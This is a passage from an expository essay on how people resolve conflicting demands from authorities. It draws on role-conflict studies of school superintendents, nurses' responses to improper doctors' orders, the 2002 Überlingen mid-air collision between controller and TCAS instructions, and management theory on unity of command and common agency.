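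Penalties account for most of the theory's success. The penalty rule is correct about 82% of the time on average across the four situations, and knowing a superintendent's outlook adds roughly nine percentage points. Legitimacy alone predicts behavior poorly when both sides are entitled to what they ask, because it can then predict only a compromise and is wrong about any superintendent who picked a side.

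The 91% is impressive only to the extent that it beats always predicting the most common response. If nearly every superintendent said that he hired on merit, for example, always predicting merit would also score well. Guessing at random among A, B, compromise and avoidance is too low a standard, since it would be right only a quarter of the time.

### Troopers, managers and college presidents

None of the later tests described here came close to 91% accuracy. Howard Ehrlich studied Michigan state troopers in five situations. By Rinehart's account, a rule based on legitimacy predicted correctly 72% of the time in two of those situations but only 27% of the time in another. Ehrlich could not test penalties properly because the troopers could not give coherent answers about what would happen if they refused. He instead asked whether the people making the demands would insist on them, but the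 answers predicted no better than legitimacy. Delbert Miller and Fremont Shull used both legitimacy and penalties to make predictions for seven samples of business and labour leaders, and were right 71% of the time.

The theory was least accurate for the presidents of Michigan's community colleges. Murton (1973), in *Role Choice Orientation of Michigan Public Community College Presidents in Collective Bargaining*, asked what part they played when their governing board negotiated with the faculty's union. A president could act as the board's agent, speak for the faculty, mediate, or serve as a consultant to both sides. In ten cases of conflict, the theory's predictions were right only 20% of the time.

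With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval around two correct predictions runs from about 3% to 56%. The theory might have been right about half the time in a larger group, but it is very unlikely to have been right 91% of the time. The presidents' position may also explain some of the failure. The law placed the board above the president, and 15 of the 21 presidents who reported their conduct had acted as the board's agent. The other six had mediated or served as consultants, and none had spoken for the faculty.

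The researchers also meant different things by "legitimate". Rinehart illustrates this with a police post where the commander made troopers wash their patrol cars after every patrol, clean or dirty, although the department had no such policy. Gross and colleagues would have asked the troopers whether the commander had a right to expect this. Ehrlich would have asked whether they were accountable to him for it, and Miller and Shull would have asked whether the demand was "right and reasonable". A trooper could easily answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third. Murton used the "right and reasonable" wording with the college presidents, so his test partly measured whether they agreed with a demand, not just whether they accepted the other side's right to make it.

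Rinehart's own data come from 58 recruits in their first week of training with the Michigan State Police. The recruits considered five dilemmas, such as whether to report a fellow trooper who was neglecting his duty. For each one, they described the views of nine groups, including post commanders, the press and troopers' families, and said what they would probably do. What they said they would do was only weakly related to the legitimacy of a group's view or the likelihood that the group would act on it.

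Rinehart acknowledges that this study did not test the theory directly, because it included recruits who saw no conflict between the groups. The recruits also tended to think that groups with a right to their view were likely to do something if troopers ignored it. The coefficients linking the two ranged from 0.39 to 0.50, on a measure that cannot exceed 0.71. This makes any direct test difficult. If legitimacy and penalties usually go together, most real conflicts reveal little about which matters more. The informative cases, in which someone has either the right to make a demand or the power to punish a refusal but not both, are probably uncommon.

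Rinehart also asked which view the recruits would most like each group to hold. In all five dilemmas, this preference and legitimacy together predicted what the recruits expected to do better than legitimacy alone. Preferences seem to have mattered less once the recruits knew the job. Ehrlich, Rinehart and John Howell repeated the questionnaire with the 55 who had finished training and spent six months at work. By then, legitimacy and the power to apply pressure predicted their answers better than preference did.

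People in these jobs often face more than two demands. *A generalization of the role expectation conflict theory with a methodological analysis* extends the theory to any number of incompatible demands and proves that the extended version is logically consistent. It also shows that the theory could be tested in three kinds of situation, but provides no new evidence about how people behave.

### Choose, compromise or avoid

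The Dutch psychologist Evert van de Vliert proposed a simpler account in *A Three-Step Theory of Role Conflict Resolution* (1981). A person first tries to choose between the demands, using any difference in their legitimacy or in the penalties for disobeying them. If there is no difference, he looks for a compromise. If he can't find one, he avoids both demands.

Van de Vliert's order of steps removes the need to sort people by outlook, which is the hardest thing in the original theory to measure. It also accounts for cases where compromise is impossible. It is less helpful when one authority has the better right to give instructions and the other can impose the heavier penalty, because these two differences favour opposite choices.

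Neither theory covers everything people do. In *Taking Sides*, Hanning (2013) interviewed employees who deal directly with customers and sometimes face conflicting demands from the customer and the company. For example, a customer might want a bigger discount or more of the employee's time than the company allows. A customer is not quite an authority in the same sense as an employer, but the employee's job is to serve both.

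Hanning found choice, compromise and avoidance, as van de Vliert would expect. But employees also spoke up about the conflict, deceived one of the two sides, or used their own resources to satisfy both. These extra responses matter because they change the problem. An employee who objects to a company rule may get the company to withdraw its demand, and one who stays late without pay can give the customer more time. An employee who deceives one side appears to comply with both, so a survey of either side would find no conflict.

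The employees' decisions also depended on whether they thought the customer's demand was legitimate and on how much the customer or the company would lose if the employee sided against them. Gross and colleagues considered what the person choosing would lose by refusing, but not what the other parties would lose. Someone who sides with the party that would lose more therefore isn't necessarily "moral" or "expedient" in their terms.

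Sometimes people perceive a conflict that doesn't exist. In Murton's study, 16 of 22 college presidents correctly identified the role their board chairman wanted them to play, but only 8 of 19 correctly identified the role the faculty's leader wanted. Windoes (1976), in *Role of the School Superintendent in Collective Negotiations*, cites an earlier study by Stephen Hencley in which 72% of superintendents misjudged in some way what the groups around them expected. Some believed a group opposed them when it actually agreed.

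The theory can still predict what people do when they misjudge what others want from them, because it works from the demands they perceive. But a superintendent who compromises between the board and the teachers when they already agree satisfies neither, and he could have avoided this by asking them what they wanted.

### What it is like to be caught between two sides

Role conflict is common at work. Robert Kahn and colleagues surveyed 725 employed Americans for *Organizational Stress* (1964), and almost half said they were sometimes caught between two people or groups who wanted different things. In 88% of these cases, at least one side was above them in the organisation.

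Workers under more conflicting pressure were more tense, less satisfied with their jobs and less confident in the organisation. Windoes quotes Kahn and colleagues as calling such conflicts "costly for the person in emotional and interpersonal terms". Workers also had less trust in, and respect for, the people pressing them, and often had less to do with them. Withdrawing in this way brings some relief, but the person loses the chance to sort out the disagreement. Gross and colleagues had found something similar among the superintendents. According to King's thesis on the same occupation, superintendents with conflicts over hiring, promotion, salaries and budgets were less satisfied with their work.

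These are correlations, and dissatisfied workers may notice or report more conflict. Kahn and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the other people how much they wanted the worker to change, so the measure of conflict did not come only from the worker. But people may make more demands on a colleague who is already tense and doing badly. The findings still give some reason for caution about arrangements such as matrix organisations, which deliberately give an employee two bosses.

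They also suggest why people compromise even when one side is stronger. A superintendent who gives the teachers nothing this year has to deal with them again next year. Gross and colleagues' theory treats each conflict as a separate decision with foreseeable penalties, so it leaves out much of the value of a continuing relationship.

### Why Milgram's volunteers did not compromise

Milgram's two disagreeing experimenters looked equally entitled to give orders, and neither could punish anybody. Gross and colleagues predict that people in this situation will compromise, whatever their outlook. But nearly all the volunteers stopped immediately instead of compromising, which fits Milgram's view that people follow one authority completely or do nothing.

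The most likely reason for the difference is that a superintendent can give each side part of what it wants. He can recommend a 4% pay rise when one side wants 2% and the other 6%, or give three evenings a week to the town and keep the rest. In Milgram's laboratory, any further shock would have defied the experimenter who wanted to stop. A volunteer could have suggested a weaker shock or a pause to check on the learner, but the procedure did not provide for either, and neither experimenter proposed one.

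Van de Vliert's steps fit the result better. The volunteers had no difference in rank or power to help them choose and no obvious compromise, so they avoided the conflict by doing nothing. But his theory has the same problem as Milgram's idea of paralysis, since one of the experimenters had ordered them to do nothing.

The studies differ in more than whether the task can be divided. The superintendents had weeks to think, could talk to both sides and were not causing anyone pain. To isolate divisibility, a new study could let volunteers set the strength of a mild shock on a dial while two experimenters of equal rank disagreed about the setting, one asking for level 2 and the other for level 8. If volunteers settled near 5, they would be compromising under the same time pressure and with the same kind of authorities as in Milgram's laboratory. If they chose 2, their dislike of hurting someone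 would explain the choice better than either theory.

### Children choosing whom to obey

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget portrayed young children as deferring to adults more or less because they are adults. If he was right, a child who gets conflicting instructions from an adult and another child who are both in charge should follow the adult. The developmental psychologists Marta Laupa and Elliot Turiel tested this in *Children's Conceptions of Adult and Peer Authority* (1986) by interviewing American children in the first, third and fifth grades, aged roughly 6 to 11.

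The children heard stories about people giving instructions at school. Some were adults and others were children, and the school had put only some of them in charge. The interviewers asked whether each person's instruction was legitimate and, when two people gave opposite instructions, which one a child should follow. The children generally accepted the authority of another child whom the school had put in charge, and tended to choose that child over an adult who had no position there.

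The content of the instruction also mattered. The children rejected an instruction to let a fight continue, even when it came from someone with a recognised position. A conflict over whether to stop a fight is quite similar to the one in Milgram's laboratory, and the children seem to have settled it by considering the harm rather than who was speaking.

In *Children's Reasoning About Three Authority Attributes* (1991), Laupa used stories about people with different combinations of adult status, relevant knowledge and an assigned position. Children usually gave more weight to knowledge and position than to adulthood, so a child with both could outrank an adult with neither. In another study, Laupa and Turiel found that children tended to see a school principal's authority as limited to the school.

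The children therefore treated authority as tied to a particular setting rather than as a general quality that some people have more of. This is hard to explain if people look for the highest-ranking person present, because an adult passing through a school playground has higher social status than a ten-year-old monitor.

### What breaks a tie, and what people only say

The superintendents and the schoolchildren both favoured the person with the better right to make that particular demand. The two sets of studies are otherwise hard to compare. Gross and colleagues found that penalties often decided the matter when both sides had a right to what they asked, but they did not examine which side knew more. Laupa varied the authorities' knowledge but not their power to punish. No one seems to have tested knowledge against the power to punish, for instance by having a knowledgeable authority who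 cannot punish contradict an ignorant one who can.

Milgram's matched experimenters differed in none of these respects, as far as the volunteers could tell. The volunteers could choose between them only by the content of the two orders and their own wishes. Rinehart's recruits and the children who rejected the fight also chose partly on these grounds.

Almost all this evidence consists of what people told an interviewer. The children were judging stories about other children, and a child who says that a ten-year-old monitor outranks an adult may behave differently when a real adult is present. Miller and Shull asked their business leaders to imagine themselves in charge of a training programme. Rinehart's recruits were predicting how they would act in a job they had not yet started. Such predictions can be badly wrong, as when Yale students tried to forecast Milgram's results.

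Both Gross and colleagues and Murton at least asked people what they had already done. But the same person usually described the demands, their legitimacy, the likely penalties and his own response in one sitting. A superintendent who had given in to his board might remember its demand as more reasonable, or its threat as more serious, than it had seemed at the time. Either error would make the theory look more accurate than it was. A stronger test would be to ask superintendents about legitimacy and penalties before the salary negotiations began, then check the board's minutes for what they recommended.

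## What happens in hospitals, cockpits and public emergencies?

Superintendents and schoolchildren told interviewers how they would settle conflicting demands, but people may act differently at work. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling staged a conflict on real hospital wards and asked a separate group of nurses what they would do in the same situation. The nurses on the wards did almost the opposite of what the other group said they would do.

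### A doctor's order against hospital rules

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a member of Hofling's team telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. None of them had met him. He asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and to give 20 mg to a patient called Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes.

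In Hofling's study, 21 of 22 nurses set about giving a drug called Astroten on a telephoned order, although the hospital did not allow this. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, the dose was twice the maximum, and the nurses had no way to check who was calling. Hofling's team had made up the drug, which was a sugar pill, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before the patient received anything.

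At another hospital, 12 graduate nurses and 21 nursing students read a description of the call, and 31 of the 33 said they would refuse. They were different people from the nurses who took the call, most were not yet qualified, and they had no impatient doctor on the line, so the size of the gap between prediction and behaviour is uncertain. But Yale students also underestimated how many people would obey in Milgram's experiment.

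A hospital has the right to direct its nurses, so its rules count as instructions from an authority. But the conflict was lopsided, because Dr Smith was on the telephone waiting for an answer, while nobody from the hospital was there to repeat the rule or to object when a nurse broke it. The nurses later said that doctors often ordered drugs by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. The rule against telephone orders may therefore have had little force already. As with the superintendents, penalties may also have mattered more than legitimacy, since the doctor's annoyance would have been immediate.

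About half of the 21 nurses had not noticed that the dose was too high, so they can't have been choosing the doctor over the label. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, which is a judgement about his expertise as much as obedience to his order. So perhaps ten nurses knowingly followed the doctor against the printed limit.

Hofling's nurses faced a stop–go conflict, and they could have kept to the rules by doing nothing. Nearly all of them went ahead, whereas nearly all of Milgram's volunteers stopped when his two experimenters disagreed. Distance from the person giving the order can't explain this, because most volunteers defied Milgram's experimenter when he telephoned his orders. However, those volunteers could hear a man protesting, while Hofling's nurses heard no protest and had one request to deal with instead of thirty.

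### A familiar drug and someone to ask

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 hospital nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium. The caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only two prepared to give the drug.

Both samples were small, but chance can't account for the difference. The 95% confidence interval is about 77% to almost 100% for Hofling's result and about 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's.

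Three things had changed at once. A nurse who knows Valium can recognise an overdose without reading the label and knows what it would do to the patient, whereas with Astroten nurses had only the label to rely on. Colleagues could also have supplied a second opinion, or just the confidence to refuse. The doctor's familiar name is the least likely explanation, since it should have made the order easier to trust, although it may also have made him easier to ring back.

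JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, attributes the lower figure to the chance to discuss the decision. That may be right, but this design can't establish that. In Hofling's version, the trial ended if a nurse went to get advice, so he could not have learned what a colleague would have said. A better study would vary the drug and the presence of a colleague separately, so that some nurses were told to give Valium while alone and others to give an unknown drug with a colleague beside them.

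Having colleagues present does not always stop people from following a wrong order. Simply Psychology reports a simulation by Delaloye and colleagues (2020) in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 pediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect order for a heart-rhythm drug. Exactly half the teams followed it, and they did so more often when team members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. The researchers did not assign teams to challenge one another well or badly, so this is only a correlation.

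Workload may determine which of these situations a nurse is in. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* found that nurses usually checked doctors' orders in pairs, partly because they feared legal trouble, but sometimes stopped doing so on busy wards and relied on routine. The same hospital, under the same rule, could therefore resemble Rank and Jacobson's study when a ward is quiet and Hofling's when it is busy.

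Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses about orders they had thought might harm a patient. According to JoVE, nurses who had refused felt more personal responsibility than those who had complied. Milgram's agentic state would predict this difference, but hindsight could also explain it, because nurses who refused have good reason to remember feeling responsible.

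These studies show how readily clinicians follow a senior person against a rule, a label or their own training, but none of them tested a case where two doctors disagreed. A nurse has a harder problem when a cardiologist and a surgeon disagree about a drip, because she may annoy either one and both know more than she does.

### Two instructions at 36,000 feet

Pilots can receive instructions from an air traffic controller and from an onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS). The system tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. It first alerts the pilots to traffic and then, if a collision seems likely, issues a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

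On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, used the voice, flight-data and radar recordings to reconstruct what happened next.

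One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years, which left him working at two desks. He was also trying to telephone another airport about a delayed Airbus, but the backup line was faulty. Maintenance had also switched off the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through to him.

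In the Tupolev, an instructor was in command and handled the radio while another captain flew under his supervision. A copilot sat behind them with no official duties. The times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | System announces "traffic, traffic" | System announces "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet; the instructor orders the descent before the message ends | Controller gives no instruction |
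| 21:34:56 | Pilot pushes the control column forward just as the system announces "climb, climb" | System announces "descend, descend"; the pilot starts down about two seconds later |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out the instruction to climb; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:02 | Pilot pulls the column back, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
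| 21:35:05 | Pilot pushes the column forward again | |
| 21:35:10 | | System announces "increase descent", and the pilot complies |
| 21:35:13 | Controller says the other aircraft is to the right; it is to the left | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | System announces "increase climb"; the copilot points this out | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

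All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Only the Tupolev crew received conflicting instructions, because the controller had not told the Boeing's pilots to change height. The accident is therefore not a case of two crews resolving the same conflict differently.

The order of events seems to have mattered a great deal. The controller spoke seven seconds before the system issued its advisory, and by then the instructor had already ordered the descent. BFU thinks the crew would have followed the system if the controller had not spoken first. The controller's second order cut off the crew's discussion and, in BFU's view, confirmed to both pilots that they had chosen correctly. Unlike the volunteers who heard Milgram's later prods, the Tupolev's pilots were already complying, so the repetition probably settled their decision.

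BFU also suggests that the instructor trusted controllers and may have doubted that an advisory allowed him to disobey their orders, or may not have known that the Boeing would receive the opposite advisory. The recordings don't show which explanation is correct. The crew had studied the system in a classroom and practised with it in a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator.

The copilot raised the advisory twice, without effect. He had no assigned role and was speaking to the airline's chief pilot, who had decided without consulting anybody. A single dissenter also had little immediate effect in Milgram's laboratory or on the French game show, although each volunteer there had much longer to think.

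The Tupolev's crew did not freeze, which would have meant staying level and disobeying both instructions. They came closest when the pilot pulled the column back at 21:35:02, though BFU believes he was only adjusting the rate of descent. Staying level might well have saved them, though they could not have known it. The Boeing was more than 1,000 feet below its original height when the aircraft collided, and even the gentler descent that its system first called for would have taken it several hundred feet down.

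One accident can't show how often crews choose the controller. Investigators write long reports about collisions, but if the crew had followed the system that night, they would probably have landed in Barcelona and only had to fill in a form. However, Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, between two airliners carrying 677 people, in circumstances nearly identical to those at Überlingen.

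### Which instruction had priority?

A warning system is neither a person nor a body, so it is not an authority in its own right. Pilots have a duty to follow it only because airlines and regulators tell them to. In 2002 those organisations gave different answers about what to do when a controller disagreed:

- The Tupolev's operations manual described obeying controllers as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and called the system an additional instrument. It also prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory.
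- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, described the system as an aid in its flight procedures and left the choice of action to the pilot's "best judgement". A technical annex warned pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory.
- The manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, but told pilots to follow advisories that were inconsistent with a controller's clearance.
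- The manual of the Boeing's operator told crews to act on an advisory immediately and never to manoeuvre against it.

The Tupolev crew's own manual therefore also contained conflicting instructions. By descending, they followed its passage about controllers but broke its prohibition. Russian rules of the air may have given them another reason to descend, since they required a pilot to do so on seeing another aircraft at the same height on his left, and the Boeing was on the left. That rule did not apply in German airspace, where the crew were flying, and the BFU thought that right-of-way rules made no practical difference.

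Albright considers it unfair to blame the Russian pilots, because American regulations clearly put the system first while ICAO's did not address the question. That is slightly overstated, since the technical annex contained a warning, but a warning in a volume of equipment specifications was not much help to a pilot. A European leaflet told pilots to follow the advisory in this exact conflict, but it had no legal force for either airline.

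In October 2002, three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory whether a contrary order from a controller came before, during or after it. This wording covers the Tupolev crew's case, in which the conflicting instructions came seven seconds apart. International rules now give the advisory priority. According to IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, a guide based on ICAO's provisions, pilots "shall follow the RA" (resolution advisory) even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. They must also tell the controller at once if this takes them away from their clearance. The Swiss aviation office, FOCA, gives the same rule in *Resolution advisories* (2025).

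There are good reasons to follow the collision-avoidance system rather than the controller. The system recalculated the danger every second, while the controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so he could not see the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. The system had also coordinated with the other aircraft, which the controller had not done. It works only if both crews follow it, because a pilot who does the opposite of what it instructs may fly into one who is obeying.

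Even with this rule, the controller may not know what the system has advised. In 2002, ICAO's procedures already required controllers to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported an advisory. But the Boeing's pilots didn't report theirs until 23 seconds after it was issued, because one of them had been away from his seat and the frequency was busy. The controller missed the report. BFU therefore also recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to the ground automatically.

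### Do pilots follow the priority rule?

Some crews have still followed controllers over the collision-avoidance system since the rule changed. In June 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally near Bern. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew at first obeyed the system's advisory, then went back to the controller's instructions.

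For figures on compliance in general, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They analysed 1,176 advisories that lasted long enough for a pilot to respond. They judged the responses in two ways, and *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* summarises the results:

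| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Required vertical speed after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Required vertical speed after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Opposite direction after 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

By Method A, a third of pilots went the wrong way, but by Method B hardly any did. Method B makes more allowance for crews who have to reverse direction, for example from a climb to a descent. A heavy aircraft takes time to do this, so many of the responses classed as "opposite" under Method A were probably late ones. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to adopt measures based on Method B in 2025, which is a reason to prefer the lower figure. But by either method, pilots were responding as required to only a little over half of the advisories after 12 seconds.

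These figures don't measure how pilots resolve conflicts between a controller and the system. The radar study covered all advisories, including the many in which no controller had given a conflicting instruction. It also did not examine pilots' reasons, and a pilot who responds too weakly may just be slow. To study the conflicts, researchers would have to match each advisory with the radio recordings and pick out the cases in which a controller had ordered the opposite.

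*TCAS RA Survey*, which covers the five years up to 2017, found that about 36% of pilots had received an advisory. About 5% of pilots, or roughly one in seven of those who had received one, had been in an aircraft whose crew did not follow an advisory as commanded, or at all. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, surveyed 3,800 pilots jointly with IATA and found that the main reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft. Pilots may therefore disregard advisories more often because of what they see than because of what a controller tells them. The Tupolev's crew could also see the Boeing, but at night they could not judge its height or path.

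### A president against stay-at-home advice

In March 2020, many of Brazil's state governors and mayors were closing businesses and asking people to stay at home because of the pandemic, while President Jair Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the danger and advised against isolation. In *More than Words*, Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2023) combined election results with location data from about 60 million mobile phones and records of credit card spending to measure how people responded.

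They could not just compare the president's supporters with everyone else, because places that voted for him may have differed from the start in income, jobs or infection rates. Instead they compared changes. If *P* is the level of social distancing in places that supported him and *O* the level elsewhere, the effect is

(*P* after − *P* before) − (*O* after − *O* before)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of people staying at home fell from 50% to 46% in the president's strongholds and rose from 50% to 51% elsewhere. The estimated effect of his intervention would be −4 − 1 = −5 percentage points. This method assumes that, without the intervention, the share would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of place. An early version of *More than Words* supports this assumption, since it found no significant difference between their earlier trends.

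After the president spoke, social distancing declined in localities that supported him, relative to those where his support was weaker, and card spending rose immediately. Ajzenman and colleagues describe the effect on distancing as large. It came mainly from places with more local media, active Twitter accounts and a larger share of evangelical Christians, an important part of his electorate. The link with media makes it more likely that people were responding to his words rather than to something else that happened that week.

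The Brazilian president's words had more effect where more people had voted for him, so political allegiance influenced which authority people followed. Rank can't explain the difference, since he held the same office everywhere and the same speeches were available to everyone. Expertise can't explain it either, since he was contradicting the scientists. The result is closer to what engaged followership predicts.

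The phone and voting data describe localities, so they don't establish which people changed their behaviour. If two towns differ by 40 percentage points in their support for the president, and only his supporters respond to him, a gap of 2 points in distancing would mean a change of 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points among supporters. But the same gap could appear if his speeches alarmed his opponents into staying at home more. Separating these possibilities requires data on individuals' politics and movements.

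It is also unclear whether the president was giving an order. Staying at home did not disobey him in the way that opening a shop against a governor's decree disobeyed the governor. By playing down the danger, he gave people a reason to believe that going out was safe, so he acted as a rival expert as much as a rival commander. His advice against isolation was closer to an instruction. *Brazilian Presidential Pronouncements in the Pandemic* found that his statements often contained rules that were implicit, inaccurate or opposed to experts' recommendations. A supporter might reasonably have taken such a statement as permission to go out. Permission alone can change behaviour a good deal, as it did for the people who could choose whether to kill beetles.

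The same ambiguity arose in the United States in April 2020, when President Donald Trump wrote "LIBERATE MICHIGAN!" on Twitter while the governor's stay-at-home order was in force. Only the governor's order was binding, but the president's supporters could easily have read his message as encouragement to ignore it. Researchers can compare counties within a state that were under the same governor's order but differed in their support for the president. Comparing states with governors from different parties would help to show whether people were following the president or rejecting a governor they had voted against.

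## Why do organisations try to give each person one boss?

The Tupolev's crew had to choose between a controller and a warning system because the organisations that wrote their rules had not agreed on which took priority. Many organisations try to keep people out of that position by giving each person one superior, a principle managers call unity of command.

The best-known advocate of giving each person one boss was Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer and executive. According to Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, Fayol developed his ideas after a work stoppage that he blamed on management, and he set out 14 principles in a book published in 1916. One was that "an employee should receive orders from one superior only". Lumen Learning traces this to the biblical saying that no man can serve two masters.

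HRM Guide, a website about personnel management, reports that Fayol considered dual command one of the greatest sins of management. He thought it would make subordinates uncertain and hesitant, bring their managers into conflict with each other, and undermine authority.

Studies of role conflict give Fayol some support, since workers under conflicting pressure were more tense and trusted the people pressing them less. Milgram's experiment with two disagreeing experimenters is weaker evidence, because the volunteers may have welcomed the order to stop rather than been unsure whom to obey.

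### Simon's objection

The political scientist Herbert Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, compared principles like Fayol's to proverbs. People can justify caution with "look before you leap" or speed with "he who hesitates is lost", but neither saying helps them choose between the two. Simon thought that unity of command conflicted in the same way with the equally respectable principle that organisations should use specialists.

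His main target was Luther Gulick, an American scholar of administration who had defended a strict one-boss rule in 1937. Gulick admitted that following the rule rigidly might produce absurdities, but he thought these were trivial beside the "confusion, inefficiency and irresponsibility" that having several bosses would certainly cause. He thought even Frederick Taylor, the pioneer of scientific management, had made this mistake by wanting factory workers to take orders directly from separate foremen for machinery, materials and speed.

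In Simon's definition, a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets someone else's decision guide him, whatever he thinks of its merits. This lets organisations leave each decision to whoever knows most about it. For example, an officer decides whether a firefighter should use a two-inch hose or an extinguisher, because the officer knows more.

Most jobs, however, draw on several kinds of expertise, and under strict single command only one kind of expert can give a worker orders. Simon's example is an accountant who works in a school department under an educator. The city's finance department knows far more about accounting than the educator does, but it can only advise the accountant. Similarly, the official in charge of the city's vehicles can't give a fire truck driver orders about looking after the engine.

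Simon accepted that extra bosses would cause some confusion, but thought more expert decisions might make up for it. Judging whether they did would require weighing the two effects, and neither principle gave a way to do that. He complained that nobody had published evidence that Taylor was wrong, only loose arguments like Gulick's.

Simon also claimed, more boldly, that no administrative organisation had ever had unity of command in Gulick's sense. A department head who follows the accounting office's procedure for ordering supplies is under that office's authority on that matter. Gulick could have answered that the department head follows the procedure only because his own superior expects him to, much as pilots follow a collision-avoidance system because airlines and regulators require it. Simon saw that defining authority differently would allow this defence. But the principle would then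 rule out very little, since most second bosses get their power from someone higher up.

Simon thought a weaker rule was easier to defend. People may receive orders from several superiors, but the organisation should settle on one particular person whose order prevails when two of them clash, and it should punish disobedience only to enforce that person's orders. Among the superintendents in Massachusetts, penalties predicted choices much better than legitimacy did, which suggests that the part about punishment matters a great deal. Naming one boss as supreme may achieve little if the other one controls promotions.

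Simon pointed out that his weaker rule also solves fewer problems. It doesn't settle who should give orders about what, and when a conflict arises, one side's expertise has little influence. Suppose a city's training officer has a say over how the police train recruits, but the police chief prevails if they disagree. The chief will then settle any dispute using knowledge of police work, and knowledge of training will count for little. Simon thought this explained why specialist supervisors so often complained that they could not enforce their instructions.

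In the drip example, a hospital could let the surgeon have the final say the day before an operation. The nurse would know what to do, and the patient would be less likely to bleed. But unless the surgeon consulted the cardiologist, nobody with the power to decide would be thinking mainly about clots.

### Two managers by design

A matrix organisation deliberately gives up Fayol's principle by having each employee answer to two managers, who usually represent different kinds of expertise or different goals. Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986) gives the example of a brand manager who reports to both the marketing and the financial vice-president, each of whom has some control over the brand manager's pay. In Simon's terms, the financial vice-president can now give orders as well as advice.

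This makes conflict between the two managers part of the employee's ordinary work. Suppose the marketing vice-president wants a large advertising campaign this spring and the financial vice-president wants to cut spending. The brand manager can look for a budget that both will accept, as the school superintendents did with salaries. If there isn't one, the two vice-presidents have to agree or take the matter to someone above both of them.

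Appeals like this take time. Simon described how, in a large organisation, a question may have to go up several levels to reach a common superior and then come back down as an order. He was criticising tall hierarchies, where people who need to work together can have this problem even if each has only one boss. A matrix could therefore save time on routine matters, because the brand manager can deal with finance directly, but lose time when the two sides disagree.

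The national survey by Kahn and colleagues gives some reason to expect more strain among employees with two bosses, but it covered workers in general and did not compare matrix organisations with others. Companies probably adopt a matrix because their work already requires several kinds of expertise, so their employees might face conflicting demands under any structure. Following the same teams before and after they gain a second boss, alongside similar teams that keep one, would therefore show the effect of the second boss better than comparing companies would. Researchers would need to measure the quality of decisions as well as their speed, because Simon defends multiple bosses on the grounds that they lead to better decisions.

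### One agent, several principals

Economists have approached the problem through pay. In their models, a principal is someone who wants work done, and an agent is the person who does it. The principal usually can't observe how hard the agent works, only the results, which also depend on luck. So the principal offers a bonus for good results. Economists call it common agency when several principals try to influence the same agent.

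Bernheim and Whinston distinguish two ways common agency arises. In delegated common agency, the principals choose to share an agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through the same broker. In intrinsic common agency, the agent already has the power to make a decision that affects the principals, who all try to influence it. Bernheim and Whinston count the brand manager as an intrinsic case, along with a firm that pays taxes to both state and federal governments.

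In their model, the principals announce their payments at the same time, without cooperating. Each can observe the results and knows the agent will respond to the sum of all the offers. Bernheim and Whinston looked for an equilibrium, a set of offers that no principal would want to change given what the others offered.

They proved that, whatever the agent ends up doing, the principals' combined offers get him to do it at the lowest possible cost. This is because any principal can cancel out the others' offers within his own and so, in effect, set the total. If a cheaper total would produce the same action, that principal would switch to it.

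But the principals may get the agent to do the wrong thing. If they can't observe the agent's effort, even a united group may have to settle for less than the ideal, and when it does, separate principals will generally do worse still. This result depends on the effort being hidden. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, in *Common Agency and Coordination*, found that when everyone has complete information, competing principals can still reach an efficient action, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

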